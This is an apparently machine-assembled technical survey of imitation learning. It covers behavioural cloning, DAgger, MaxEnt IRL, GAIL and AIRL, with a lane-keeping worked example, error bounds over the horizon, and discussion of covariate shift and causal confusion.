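# Imitation learning from behavioural cloning to reward recovery: BC, DAgger, MaxEnt IRL, GAIL and AIRL

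## What imitation learning starts from and what it returns

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from examples of an expert performing it. A person drives a car or pilots a model helicopter, a computer records the situation and the person's action at each moment, and a training procedure turns the record into a rule for acting. Some authors call this learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning. Many accounts of the field begin with ALVINN, a driving system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. It used a neural network with one hidden layer of five units to map coarse camera images to steering directions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the key successes, along with AlphaGo, which was first trained to imitate human games and later beat a human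 master at Go.

People can often show what they cannot write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative to imitation learning, trains by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a numerical reward after each step, and changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. This needs no expert, but somebody has to write the reward, and the learner may need millions of steps to find out what earns it. For some tasks, writing the reward is the hard part. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) mention "socially acceptable" behaviour as something a formula captures badly, and warn that a naive reward can produce behaviour that nobody intended.

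The expert can be a person, a planning algorithm or another trained network, and it need not be optimal. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that a plain imitator is not expected to outperform its expert. Imitation is still useful, for instance to replace a planner that is too slow for real-time use with a small network that runs in a fixed time.

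### The lane example and the notation

In this example, a car is either in its lane or outside it. At each step the driver either steers or drifts. Steering puts the car in the lane at the next step, and drifting puts it outside, wherever it was before. Each step outside the lane carries a penalty of 1. The car starts in the lane, and the episode lasts 100 steps.

| State | Action | Next state | Cost of this step |
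|---|---|---|---|
| on | steer | on | 0 |
| on | drift | off | 0 |
| off | steer | on | 1 |
| off | drift | off | 1 |

A step incurs a cost if the car is off the lane at that step, so a drift at step 10 adds to the total cost at step 11. The first step always has zero cost, and the maximum total is 99.

This car example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A state s describes everything about the current situation that the future depends on, and an action a is what the driver does in that state. The dynamics P(s'|s,a) give the probability that state s' follows when the driver takes action a in state s. In the lane example, every such probability is 0 or 1. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. Real systems seldom have access to the state itself. ALVINN, for example, received an image of the road instead. Many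 papers still write s for such an observation.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The letter π stands for the learner's policy and π_E for the expert's. In the lane example the expert steers in both states. The horizon T is the number of steps in an episode, here 100. The cost C(s,a) is a number between 0 and 1, and the total cost of a policy is its expected sum over the episode:

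J(π) = E[C(s₁,a₁) + C(s₂,a₂) + … + C(s_T,a_T)]

A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and papers differ in which they use. The learner observes neither during training, but it still aims to bring J(π) down to J(π_E). Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) call the difference between J(π) and J(π_E) the imitation gap in *Of Moments and Matching*.

The learner has demonstrations, which are records of the states the expert went through and the actions it took. In the lane example, one demonstration is the pair (on, steer) repeated a hundred times. It has no entry for the state off, although the expert would know what to do there. A demonstration also records only the action the expert chose, not the probabilities of choosing others. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat separately the case in which the learner sees the expert's states but not its actions. The methods here all assume that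 the record includes the actions.

One more quantity matters for the later methods. Let d_π(s) be the share of an episode's steps that policy π spends in state s, on average. Multiplying by the chance of each action gives the occupancy measure,

ρ_π(s,a) = d_π(s) · π(a|s),

which describes how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The expert's occupancy measure in the lane example is 1 for (on, steer) and 0 for everything else. Suppose instead that a driver tosses a fair coin at every step. The car is on the lane at step 1 and on it half the time afterwards, so d(on) = (1 + 99 × 0.5)/100 = 0.505 and d(off) = 0.495. Halving these gives 0.2525 for each of the two pairs that start on the lane and 0.2475 for each of the two that start off it.

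Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a version without a fixed horizon. They number the steps from 0 and weight a visit at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so that later visits count for less. The weighted visits then add up to

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s | π).

Either way, the total cost becomes a weighted sum. With a fixed horizon, J(π) = T · Σ ρ_π(s,a) C(s,a), which gives 100 × 0.495 = 49.5 for the coin-tosser. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same total cost under any cost function, so a learner may be able to match the expert's performance without knowing the cost.

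The occupancy measure also determines the policy in every state the policy visits, because dividing ρ(s,a) by the sum of ρ over all actions in s gives π(a|s). In states the expert never visits, such as those off the lane, both quantities are zero and the ratio is undefined.

### Covariate shift

Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and the inputs it receives in use. In imitation learning, the learner trains on the expert's states, but in use it receives the states it reaches through its own actions. The two would match if the learner copied the expert perfectly. In the lane example, a learner that drifts even once reaches a state that does not appear in its training data.

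Ordinary supervised learning does not have this problem, because its predictions do not affect later inputs. If a program that sorts photographs mislabels one, the next photograph is still the one that would have come anyway. The theory behind such programs assumes that all examples, in training and in use, are drawn independently from one distribution, so error on held-out data predicts error in use. That assumption can fail in supervised learning too, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, but the classifier does not cause that shift, whereas an imitator changes its own inputs by acting.

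Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the point as a difference between two objectives. Let ℓ(s,π) measure how badly π reproduces the expert's action in state s. Supervised training minimises

the average of ℓ(s,π) over states drawn from d_E, the expert's distribution,

while good behaviour requires a small value of

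the average of ℓ(s,π) over states drawn from d_π, the learner's own.

In the second expression, π appears in both the loss and the distribution, so every change to the policy also changes the data used to evaluate it. When the dynamics are unknown, we can't calculate d_π and can only sample from it by running the policy. The problem is also non-convex even when ℓ is convex, so a local minimum may not be the global minimum.

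*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) recounts a video-game experiment that shows how misleading the first objective can be. A person steers a car round a track, and a linear regression learns to predict the steering angles from the screen images. The resulting controller soon drives off the road. Once the car strays from the middle of the road, the images look unlike nearly everything in the recordings, so the next prediction is worse and the car strays further. The obvious explanations do not apply, because a linear predictor is good enough for the task, the error on held-out recordings is close to the training error, and a very large training set does not help.

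*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the mechanism as feedback from past actions to later inputs. This feedback can run through the dynamics, as in Bagnell's game, or directly, when the policy takes its own previous action as an input. For example, a car that has learned that braking usually follows braking may brake once by mistake and then keep braking.

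The feedback does more damage in some problems than in others. Ross and Bagnell (2010) established in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, in the worst case, the expected extra cost grows with the square of the horizon. Swamy and colleagues use two toy problems to illustrate the range. In LOOP, the learner can enter a state that no demonstration covers and keep making mistakes there until the episode ends. In CLIFF, the learner can never recover from a single mistake. The lane example resembles LOOP because one steer always brings the car back, provided the learner knows to steer.

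### Five methods

Behavioural cloning (BC) fits a policy to the recorded state-action pairs using only supervised learning. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) runs the current policy, obtains the expert's action for each state visited, adds these labels to the data and trains again. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL; Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour likely while assuming no more than the demonstrations require. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon) trains a classifier to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce pairs that the classifier labels as the expert's. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL; Fu and colleagues) also trains a policy against a classifier, but structures the classifier so that a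 reward can be recovered from it. This reward is meant to remain useful when the dynamics change.

Behavioural cloning is still the dominant paradigm for learning from demonstrations, according to *Learning When to Stop* (2026). The reasons for going beyond it lie in how each method gets information about the states its own policy reaches, and whether it returns a reward as well as a policy.

| Method | How it learns about its own states | What it returns |
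|---|---|---|
| BC | It does not; it has only the expert's states | Policy |
| DAgger | It runs its policy, and the expert labels the states it reaches | Policy |
| MaxEnt IRL | It computes how often it would visit each state, from a model of the dynamics | Reward, and a policy that follows from it |
| GAIL | It runs its policy and compares its state-action pairs with the expert's | Policy |
| AIRL | It runs its policy and compares its behaviour with the expert's | Policy and reward |

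Published taxonomies classify these methods slightly differently. Cevher (2023), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, puts adversarial methods in a single row and enters "maybe" under reward learning, which is fair because the row covers both GAIL and AIRL.

Researchers disagree about whether a reward is worth recovering. Ho and Ermon observe that inverse reinforcement learning is often evaluated by the quality of the actions it leads to. They question why, if good actions are the goal, a learner should first recover a cost function that does not directly specify how to act. Fu and colleagues answer that a policy transfers poorly to a new environment. Suppose someone rewired the car in the lane example so that steering led off the lane and drifting led onto it. The policy "steer" would then be wrong at every step, but the car could still learn the right behaviour by retraining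 on the reward "minus 1 for each step off the lane".

Osa and colleagues give a real example of the same kind, a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a cost for footsteps as a function of terrain features, so its planner could handle terrain it had not seen. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the learner will ever have to act under dynamics that differ from those in the demonstrations. Even if it will, the advantage depends on recovering the right reward, which demonstrations alone do not determine. Ziebart and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the expert's.

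### What a method consumes

Together, these methods use five kinds of resource: demonstrations, expert queries, environment steps, a model of the dynamics, and repeated solutions of a reinforcement-learning problem. No method uses all five.

All five methods start from demonstrations, which take the expert's time to produce. These demonstrations cover the states the expert visits while doing the task well.

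An expert query is a request for the expert's action in a state that the learner has reached. The resulting state-action pair has the same form as one from a demonstration, but the learner's behaviour determined the state. Of the five methods, only DAgger uses queries. Ho and Ermon rule them out from the start. Their learner gets a fixed set of trajectories, no further contact with the expert and no reward signal. Queries are easy to answer when the expert is a program. In driving, by contrast, a human expert has to give the right steering angle while the learner's policy controls the car, and Spencer and colleagues consider this kind of labelling impractical in many settings.

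An environment step is one action that the learner executes during training, in a simulator or in the real world. DAgger, GAIL and AIRL need these steps, but behavioural cloning does not. A step in a driving game takes a fraction of a second of computing, while a step on a real road with a half-trained policy may wreck the car.

A model of the dynamics is the rule P(s'|s,a) in a form that a program can calculate with. It gives a learner more than a simulator does. A simulator returns one next state at a time, so the learner has to estimate visit frequencies from many runs, whereas a program with the model can calculate those frequencies without any runs. Ziebart and colleagues had a model because their environment was the road network around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states, and a road map already specifies where each turn leads. Summaries often blur the distinction between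 a model and a simulator. For example, Cevher's table lists inverse reinforcement learning as needing access to the environment, which covers both.

The last resource is the computation needed to test candidate rewards. A classical inverse method must solve a full reinforcement-learning or planning problem to find out what behaviour a candidate reward would produce, then adjust the reward and solve the problem again. This is the inner loop, and Ho and Ermon report that many methods with one require an extremely large amount of computation. In MaxEnt IRL, the inner loop is a backward and a forward sweep over the states at every reward update. GAIL and AIRL avoid repeated full solutions by improving the policy a little after each update of the classifier, which requires environment steps instead.

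## Cloning the expert from recorded demonstrations

Behavioural cloning goes back to ALVINN, although the first version did not learn from a driver. Pomerleau (1988) trained it on 1,200 artificial road images, each paired with the curve that would bring the vehicle back to the road centre seven metres ahead. The network then drove a converted van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods. Pomerleau already foresaw a difficulty with learning from a human, because the network would need examples of how to return to the centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

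In Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the version with five hidden units learned from a person, who drove the van at about four miles per hour for five minutes while the network trained on the current camera image and steering direction. Because a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates a recovery, the software shifted each image sideways, seven times in each direction in steps of 0.25 metres, and corrected the steering label to match. The van then drove itself at up to 20 miles per hour, its mechanical limit, on roads from a dirt track to a two-lane highway. This correction requires calculating how the driver would have steered from each shifted position. Few tasks allow that calculation, and plain cloning does not use it.

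### The procedure

1. Collect n demonstrations, each a list of T state-action pairs.
2. Set some whole demonstrations aside for validation. Neighbouring steps of one demonstration are much alike, so a random split by step would put near-copies of the training pairs into the validation set.
3. Choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the policy predicts the recorded actions.
4. Adjust the policy's parameters to reduce the loss, and stop when the loss on the validation demonstrations no longer falls.
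5. Roll the policy out, which means running it in the environment for full episodes and measuring how well it does the task.

The simplest loss is the 0–1 loss, which counts wrong predictions. For a steering angle, squared error is a natural choice. The logarithmic loss, or log loss, applies to policies that give a probability to each action:

the sum over all recorded pairs of log(1/π(a|s)).

A clone that steers with probability 0.99 when it is on the lane adds about 0.01 to this sum for each recorded (on, steer) pair, while one that steers with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69.

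The rollout matters because a low validation loss does not guarantee success at the task, as Bagnell's driving game shows. *Physical AI* adds that demonstrations may contain errors and mix the styles of several operators, which is another reason to test full episodes. How closely validation loss tracks reward depends partly on which loss is used. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) compared the two over one training run on a simulated walking task. They moved closely together with the log loss, but with squared error some policies had nearly the same validation loss and quite different rewards.

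### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell's bound connects the error rate on the expert's states with the total cost of the clone's own episodes. Let ε be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states in the expert's episodes. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε.

The derivation is short when the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state. We can let the clone and the expert start in the same state and share the same randomness, so that whenever they take the same action in the same state, they also reach the same next state.

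1. Until their first disagreement, the clone and the expert are in the same state.
2. Let ε_t be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert in the state the expert occupies at step t. The first disagreement can fall on step t only if the clone disagrees in that state, so this has probability at most ε_t.
3. The probability of any disagreement during the episode is therefore at most ε₁ + … + ε_T. Since ε is the average of these numbers, the sum is Tε.
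4. An episode without a disagreement costs exactly what the expert's costs. An episode with one costs at most T more, because each step costs between 0 and 1.
5. The expected extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

Step 4 is the pessimistic step because it allows a single mistake to ruin the whole episode. The argument for DAgger is that, when the expert could recover from any mistake with little added loss, training on the learner's own states can replace one factor of T with that added loss.

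In some problems a single mistake does add that much cost, so no better bound in terms of T and ε is possible. A three-state example shows this. The expert is in a start state at step 1 and a good state at every later step. The clone errs with probability Tε in the start state and never in the good state. Because the start state makes up only 1/T of the expert's episode, the average error is ε. Suppose the wrong action costs 1 and leads to a bad state that also costs 1 per step, and the clone, which has no data there, stays in it. The clone then has a total cost of T with probability Tε, so the expected extra cost is exactly T²ε.

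Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which the clone has learned the correct rule and still fails. A player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons. From the second round on, the right button is the exclusive-or of the picture and the previous answer, so one wrong press inverts every later answer until a second slip inverts them back. The expert never slipped, so the demonstrations contain no example of getting back on track. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen (2006) that fits this flipping mechanism. With slip probability ε, the expected number of wrong answers in T rounds is

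T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2,

which comes to about 28.7 for 100 rounds and a slip rate of 1%. For small ε it grows in proportion to T²ε.

In the lane example, suppose the clone drifts with probability 0.01 on the lane. It has no data from off the lane, and suppose that it always drifts there. Once off, it never returns. It is on the lane at step t only if it has steered at all t − 1 earlier steps, which has probability 0.99^(t−1). Adding these probabilities over 100 steps gives (1 − 0.99^100)/0.01, or about 63.4 steps on the lane, and so

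100 − (1 − 0.99^100)/0.01 ≈ 36.6 steps off it.

The bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which exceeds the worst possible total of 99, so it is uninformative at this error rate. It is more informative for smaller errors. With a drift probability of 0.001, the clone is off the lane for an average of 4.8 steps in an episode of 100 and 18.6 in an episode of 200, against bounds of 10 and 40, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the number of steps off the lane.

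Almost all of this cost comes from the clone's behaviour outside the lane. A clone that drifted with probability 0.01 in both states would spend only 0.99 steps outside the lane. The two clones would score the same on held-out demonstrations because the expert never left the lane.

### Log loss and the horizon

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for querying the expert. Foster and colleagues reopened the question by looking at the number of demonstrations n instead of a fixed error rate ε. Let N be the number of policies the learner chooses among, and let R be the range of the total reward over an episode. Assume also that the expert is realizable, meaning that its policy is one of the N. (For a neural network N is infinite, and the theory replaces log N with another measure of the class's complexity.)

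The older analysis multiplied two results. Cloning with the 0–1 loss reduces ε to the order of log N / n, and the imitation gap is at most of order RTε. Together they give RT log N / n, which is quadratic in T when every step can earn a reward of up to 1. Each result is tight, but for different problems. If one episode in n enters an unusual stretch of road where the clone is wrong at every step, ε is about 1/n, but only that episode loses reward, so the gap is about R/n. If mistakes are instead thinly spread and any one of them can ruin an episode, every demonstration gives training T chances to expose them, so ε falls to about 1/(nT) and the gap is again about R/n.

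The proof makes this precise by comparing whole episodes. A policy π gives an episode the probability

P(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · …

The dynamics factors are the same for every candidate policy. Minimising the log loss is therefore the same as choosing the policy under which the recorded episodes are most probable, even though the learner does not know the dynamics. Statisticians have long known how close such a maximum-likelihood estimate comes to the truth in squared Hellinger distance, which for two distributions P and Q over episodes τ is

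D²(P,Q) = Σ_τ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))².

The distance between the clone's distribution and the expert's is 0 when the two are identical and 2 when they have no episode in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n. The horizon does not appear in this bound.

To turn the distance into a gap, let q be the probability that the clone and a deterministic expert disagree at least once in an episode. The gap is at most Rq, because episodes without a disagreement earn the same reward. The value of q is the same whichever of the two is driving, since their episodes are identical up to the first disagreement. This lets the proof pass from the expert's states to the clone's without paying a factor of T. Finally, q is at most 4D². The result is

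gap ≤ 4R · D² ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ)/n.

For the clone in the lane example, q is 1 − 0.99^100, or 0.634, and Rq is 62.8, which is below the quadratic bound of 100. Minimising the log loss would also rule out this clone if a better candidate were available, because ten demonstrations have probability 1 under the policy "always steer" and probability 0.99^1000, about 0.00004, under the clone. So the 36.6 steps off the lane occur only if something prevents a good fit, such as a class that lacks the expert's policy or training that stops too early. The theorem's constants are loose, though. With the four deterministic policies possible here, the theorem requires about 4,000 demonstrations to guarantee a gap below one step with 95% confidence, whereas one demonstration is enough to rule out every policy that drifts on the lane.

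The rates depend on how reward accumulates and on whether the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Rewards are sparse if R stays fixed regardless of episode length, as when the only reward is one point for reaching the goal. They are dense if each step can earn up to 1, so R = T. In the table, N₁ is the number of candidate policies for a single step, and b is the largest change, up or down, that one action can make to the expected total reward if the expert takes over afterwards. The table omits constants and most logarithmic factors.

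| Expert and policy class | Gap, sparse rewards | Gap, dense rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | R log N / n | T log N / n |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | TR log N₁ / n | T² log N₁ / n |
| Stochastic expert, shared parameters, worst case | R √(log N / n) | T √(log N / n) |
| Stochastic expert, shared parameters, small b | – | b √(T log N / n) + T log N / n |

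Nearly all practical systems share parameters across steps, usually by running one network at every step. If the expert is deterministic, the number of demonstrations these systems need for cloning grows linearly with the horizon when rewards are dense and does not grow with it when rewards are sparse. The quadratic rate still applies when each step has its own policy.

Foster and colleagues also proved that expert queries cannot improve on the dense rate in general. They constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which the expert can repair any mistake with a loss of 1 unit of reward. On this problem, every method, with or without queries, has an expected gap of at least a constant times T/n. No querying method can therefore beat cloning for every policy class, but querying can still help for particular classes, and it does when each step has a separate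 policy. They expect cloning to be unstable and querying to be useful in practice, and think the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

The 0–1 loss also achieves the better rate if the expert is deterministic and realizable, all candidate policies are deterministic, and training reaches zero error, because a policy with no errors on any step has no errors on any episode. The log loss has the advantage when the fit is imperfect. An optimisation error of ε_opt can lower the return by RTε_opt with the 0–1 loss but only by about Rε_opt with the log loss, where each error is measured in the units of its own loss.

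A stochastic expert, which may take different actions in the same state, is harder to copy. The disagreement probability q is no longer useful, because two drivers who each choose by tossing a coin will almost surely disagree within a few steps even though their policies are identical. The learner has to estimate action probabilities instead, and its error shrinks as 1/√n rather than 1/n. The main term in the gap becomes √(σ² log N / n), where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the total reward. In the worst case, σ² is of order T² under dense rewards, so the number of demonstrations needed is again quadratic in T, and querying the expert does not remove that requirement.

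If single actions have small consequences, σ² is much smaller than T². When the expert is the coin-tosser from the lane example, each toss that matters raises or lowers the expected total by half a step, which adds 0.25 to σ². Over 99 such tosses, σ² reaches 24.75, compared with a T² of 10,000. For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero and the faster rate applies again, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Walker2d and BeamRider

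Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks whose length they could change without making them harder. In Walker2d, the expert controlled the joints of a simulated two-legged figure to make it walk to the right. This expert was a small neural network that they had trained by reinforcement learning. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the expert was an existing network that used screen images to choose among nine actions. Both experts acted deterministically in the demonstrations. Each clone had its expert's architecture, started from random weights and trained with the log loss on episodes of 50 to 500 steps.

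On Walker2d the gap hardly changed with the horizon, and on BeamRider it shrank, probably because n demonstrations contain more state-action pairs when they are longer. These gaps are shares of the expert's score, because the experimenters rescaled rewards so that the expert's total averaged about 1 at every horizon. A constant share still means that the loss in unscaled reward grows linearly with the horizon, which agrees with the dense-reward rate.

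The gap did grow with length in a third task, where a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. Longer strings need a more complex policy, and the size of the expert's weights, a rough measure of complexity, grew along with the gap. A simple obstacle-avoidance task showed the same pattern more weakly. Both results are consistent with the theory, since log N may depend on T.

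The experiments support the theorem under the conditions it assumes. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, which is rarely the case when the expert is a person. The Walker2d result is also not conclusive for continuous actions. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), training with the 0–1 loss or the log loss cannot in general imitate a deterministic expert with continuous actions, where errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

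### When the class does not contain the expert

The learner's policy class is misspecified when no policy in it matches the expert. This can happen when the expert has information the policy lacks, as when a human driver hears the engine and checks the mirrors but the policy receives only one camera image. It can also happen when a small network has to imitate a large one.

The quadratic bound returns when no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. If the best policy in the class disagrees with a deterministic expert in a fraction ε_apx of the expert's states, cloning with the 0–1 loss has a gap of order RT(log N / n + ε_apx), which Foster and colleagues note is tight in general. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. If every policy available to the lane clone drifts at least 1% of the time on the lane and always drifts when off it, no amount of data can reduce the time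 outside below 36.6 steps.

Foster and colleagues also give a log-loss guarantee without the factor of T, but it measures misspecification over whole episodes by the chi-squared divergence, which is stricter than Hellinger distance and can itself grow with the horizon. For the lane clone, this divergence equals 1/0.99^T − 1, which is 0.11 for 10 steps and 1.73 for 100.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what any method could achieve here. Their title refers to language models, which learn to predict the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far. This is cloning with the log loss, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, and supervised fine-tuning of a language model on example answers is cloning in the same sense. They looked for the smallest factor C such that

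D²(clone, expert) ≤ C · D²(best policy in the class, expert) + an error that vanishes as n grows.

If C does not depend on T, a policy class that nearly contains the expert is nearly as good as one that contains it. With the ordinary log loss, C can grow in proportion to T even for well-behaved classes, and for some problems no finite C is enough. A single recorded action can cause this, because a policy that gives it probability zero has infinite loss, however good the policy is elsewhere. Rohatgi and colleagues show that two changes bring C down to roughly T. When the expert's action probabilities are available, as they are when one network imitates another, mixing them into the loss keeps it finite. Training several clones on separate parts of the data and choosing among them by comparing whole episodes makes a bad result less likely.

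No loss that adds up separate terms for each step can do fundamentally better. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed a problem in which C must grow at least linearly with T for all such methods, even with unlimited data, and call this the next-token prediction barrier. The barrier also holds for some methods that query the expert. They acknowledge that the best policy in their construction differs from the expert by only 2^(−T), so the barrier may matter less for mismatches of a realistic size.

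The demonstrations do contain enough information to get past the barrier. The ρ-estimator compares each candidate policy with every rival by the ratio of the probabilities they give to whole episodes, and achieves a C that does not grow with the horizon. It needs no queries or environment steps, but the search over pairs of policies is impractical for large classes. This difficulty seems inherent. Rohatgi and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can bring C down to a constant, or to anything growing much more slowly than a power of T, even for a simple linear model of sequences. They leave open whether a fast algorithm could reach something like √T. For problems with two actions, they reduce C to about T/K by learning the sequence in blocks of K steps, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

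Demonstrations can also mislead a learner whose class does contain the right policy. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, takes an action drawn from a noise distribution instead. The learner tries to match the good policy without the noise. If η is 0.05, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations are free of noise, and the rest may show little of what the good policy does late in an undisturbed episode. For episodes of T steps, Sriraman and colleagues proved that once η exceeds roughly 1/T, the number of demonstrations a learner needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(T+2), even if it knows η and the noise distribution exactly. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 190 for η = 0.05 and nearly 8 billion for η = 0.2. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states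 it reaches, the number of episodes it needs is only polynomial in T.

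## Detecting covariate shift and reducing it without new labels

Held-out demonstrations contain only states the expert visited, so detecting covariate shift requires rollouts of the learned policy. A policy can perform badly in rollouts even when its validation loss is low. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an extreme example from a simulated control task. During a single training run, the cloned policy's validation loss kept falling while its performance in rollouts got worse. Saving the version with the lowest validation loss would have kept a bad controller.

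Validation loss can also rank two policies in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues trained two driving policies with the same architecture in the video game GTA V, but gave one the car's recent path as an extra input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reproduces the results. The policy with the extra input predicted held-out actions better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). When driving, it needed 2.94 interventions on average against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the collision counts varied widely.

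A policy may perform poorly in rollouts because of covariate shift or because it fits the expert badly everywhere. Comparing the states the learner and the expert occupy at each step t helps to separate the two causes. The lane clone that always drifts once outside is off the lane in 1% of episodes at step 2, 9% at step 10, 39% at step 50 and 63% at step 100. A clone that drifts with probability 0.01 in both states is off the lane in 1% of episodes at every step after the first.

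We can't count states this way when they are images or joint angles, but we can train a classifier to distinguish the learner's states at step t from the expert's. If we train it on equal numbers of each and it assigns a state probability p of being the learner's, that state is about p/(1 − p) times as common under the learner as under the expert. If the classifier does no better than chance early in the episode but much better later, the learner is drifting away from the expert.

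Policies that merely repeat the previous action need a separate test. Suppose a driver changes pedals four times in 100 steps. Repeating the previous action correctly predicts 95 of the 99 actions after the first, but a policy that does this in a rollout never changes pedals. Its accuracy is zero on the four steps where the driver switches, so those steps should be scored separately. Another test is to change the previous action in the policy's input and see whether the output changes to match.

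### Causal confusion or covariate shift

De Haan and colleagues attribute such repetition to causal confusion, in which a policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. In their example, the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on scores well on the recordings. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy fails to brake for a pedestrian. Masking the dashboard improves the driving, even though it gives the policy less information.

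A test of this idea added the previous action to the observations in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the action was shown as a small number in the corner of the screen. Identical networks trained with and without this addition all reached near-zero validation error, but those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the previous action had lower validation loss but earned less reward.

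"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" trains one network on randomly masked inputs, so that it contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n input features. To find the right subset, the learner can either ask the expert about states where the policies disagree most or run the policies and compare the rewards they earn. The query version needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger, but plain cloning needs neither expert queries nor rewards.

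Spencer and colleagues reject the causal explanation. A confounder is an unobserved common cause, but the proposed one here, the previous state and action, is fully observed. They argue that cloning would learn to ignore the brake light if it had unlimited data covering every combination of inputs and a policy class containing the expert. They therefore attribute the initial errors to limited data or a misspecified policy class, and hold that feedback then magnifies them. They also reran experiments in which cloning had done badly, including some from de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different model classes. They accept that an unobserved confounder would make cloning fail even with unlimited data.

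Much depends on whether the data cover every combination. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a network that can reproduce part of its target exactly by copying one of its inputs. This shortcut solves the imitation problem perfectly, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. The problem persists in practice. For example, a driving policy that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. According to the same paper, querying the expert is expensive, but no other fix for one such case has yet been shown to work on another.

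Some of these fixes avoid expert queries. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading input and trains the policy not to rely on it, using only recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead assume that the experimenter can choose the starting state, and use this to work out which features to mask. They prove, under certain assumptions, that their method never masks a feature that influences the expert. They test it on two small control problems, balancing a pole and reaching with a simulated arm.

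### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues classify imitation problems by whether the policy class contains the expert and whether the demonstrations cover the states the learner will reach. Their bounds use the recoverability u, the largest extra cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over immediately after. In the lane example u is 1, because the expert steers straight back. The bounds also use C, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does.

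| Regime | Class contains the expert? | Coverage | Extra cost of cloning | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | No extra condition | Can fall to zero | More data, broader class |
| Goldilocks | No | C is finite | At most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε | Reweighting with a simulator |
| Hard | No | Some states have no data, so C is infinite | Up to T²ε | Expert queries |

The lane example with a misspecified class is in the hard regime because the expert never leaves the lane. Suppose gusts of wind push the expert's car out of the lane on 5% of steps. The learner can be out of the lane at most 100% of the time, so C is at most 20. The bound for 100 steps falls from 10,000ε to 2,000ε, and the demonstrations now include the action that brings the car back.

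For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). It runs the current policy in a simulator, estimates how often the policy visits each recorded state relative to the expert, and weights the demonstrations by these ratios. It then adds the reweighted losses to those from earlier rounds and trains again. If the estimated ratios have error γ, the extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ), with no factor of C. A second version matches the distribution of next states and needs no bounded ratio, but the learner must be able to return close to the expert's distribution in one step.

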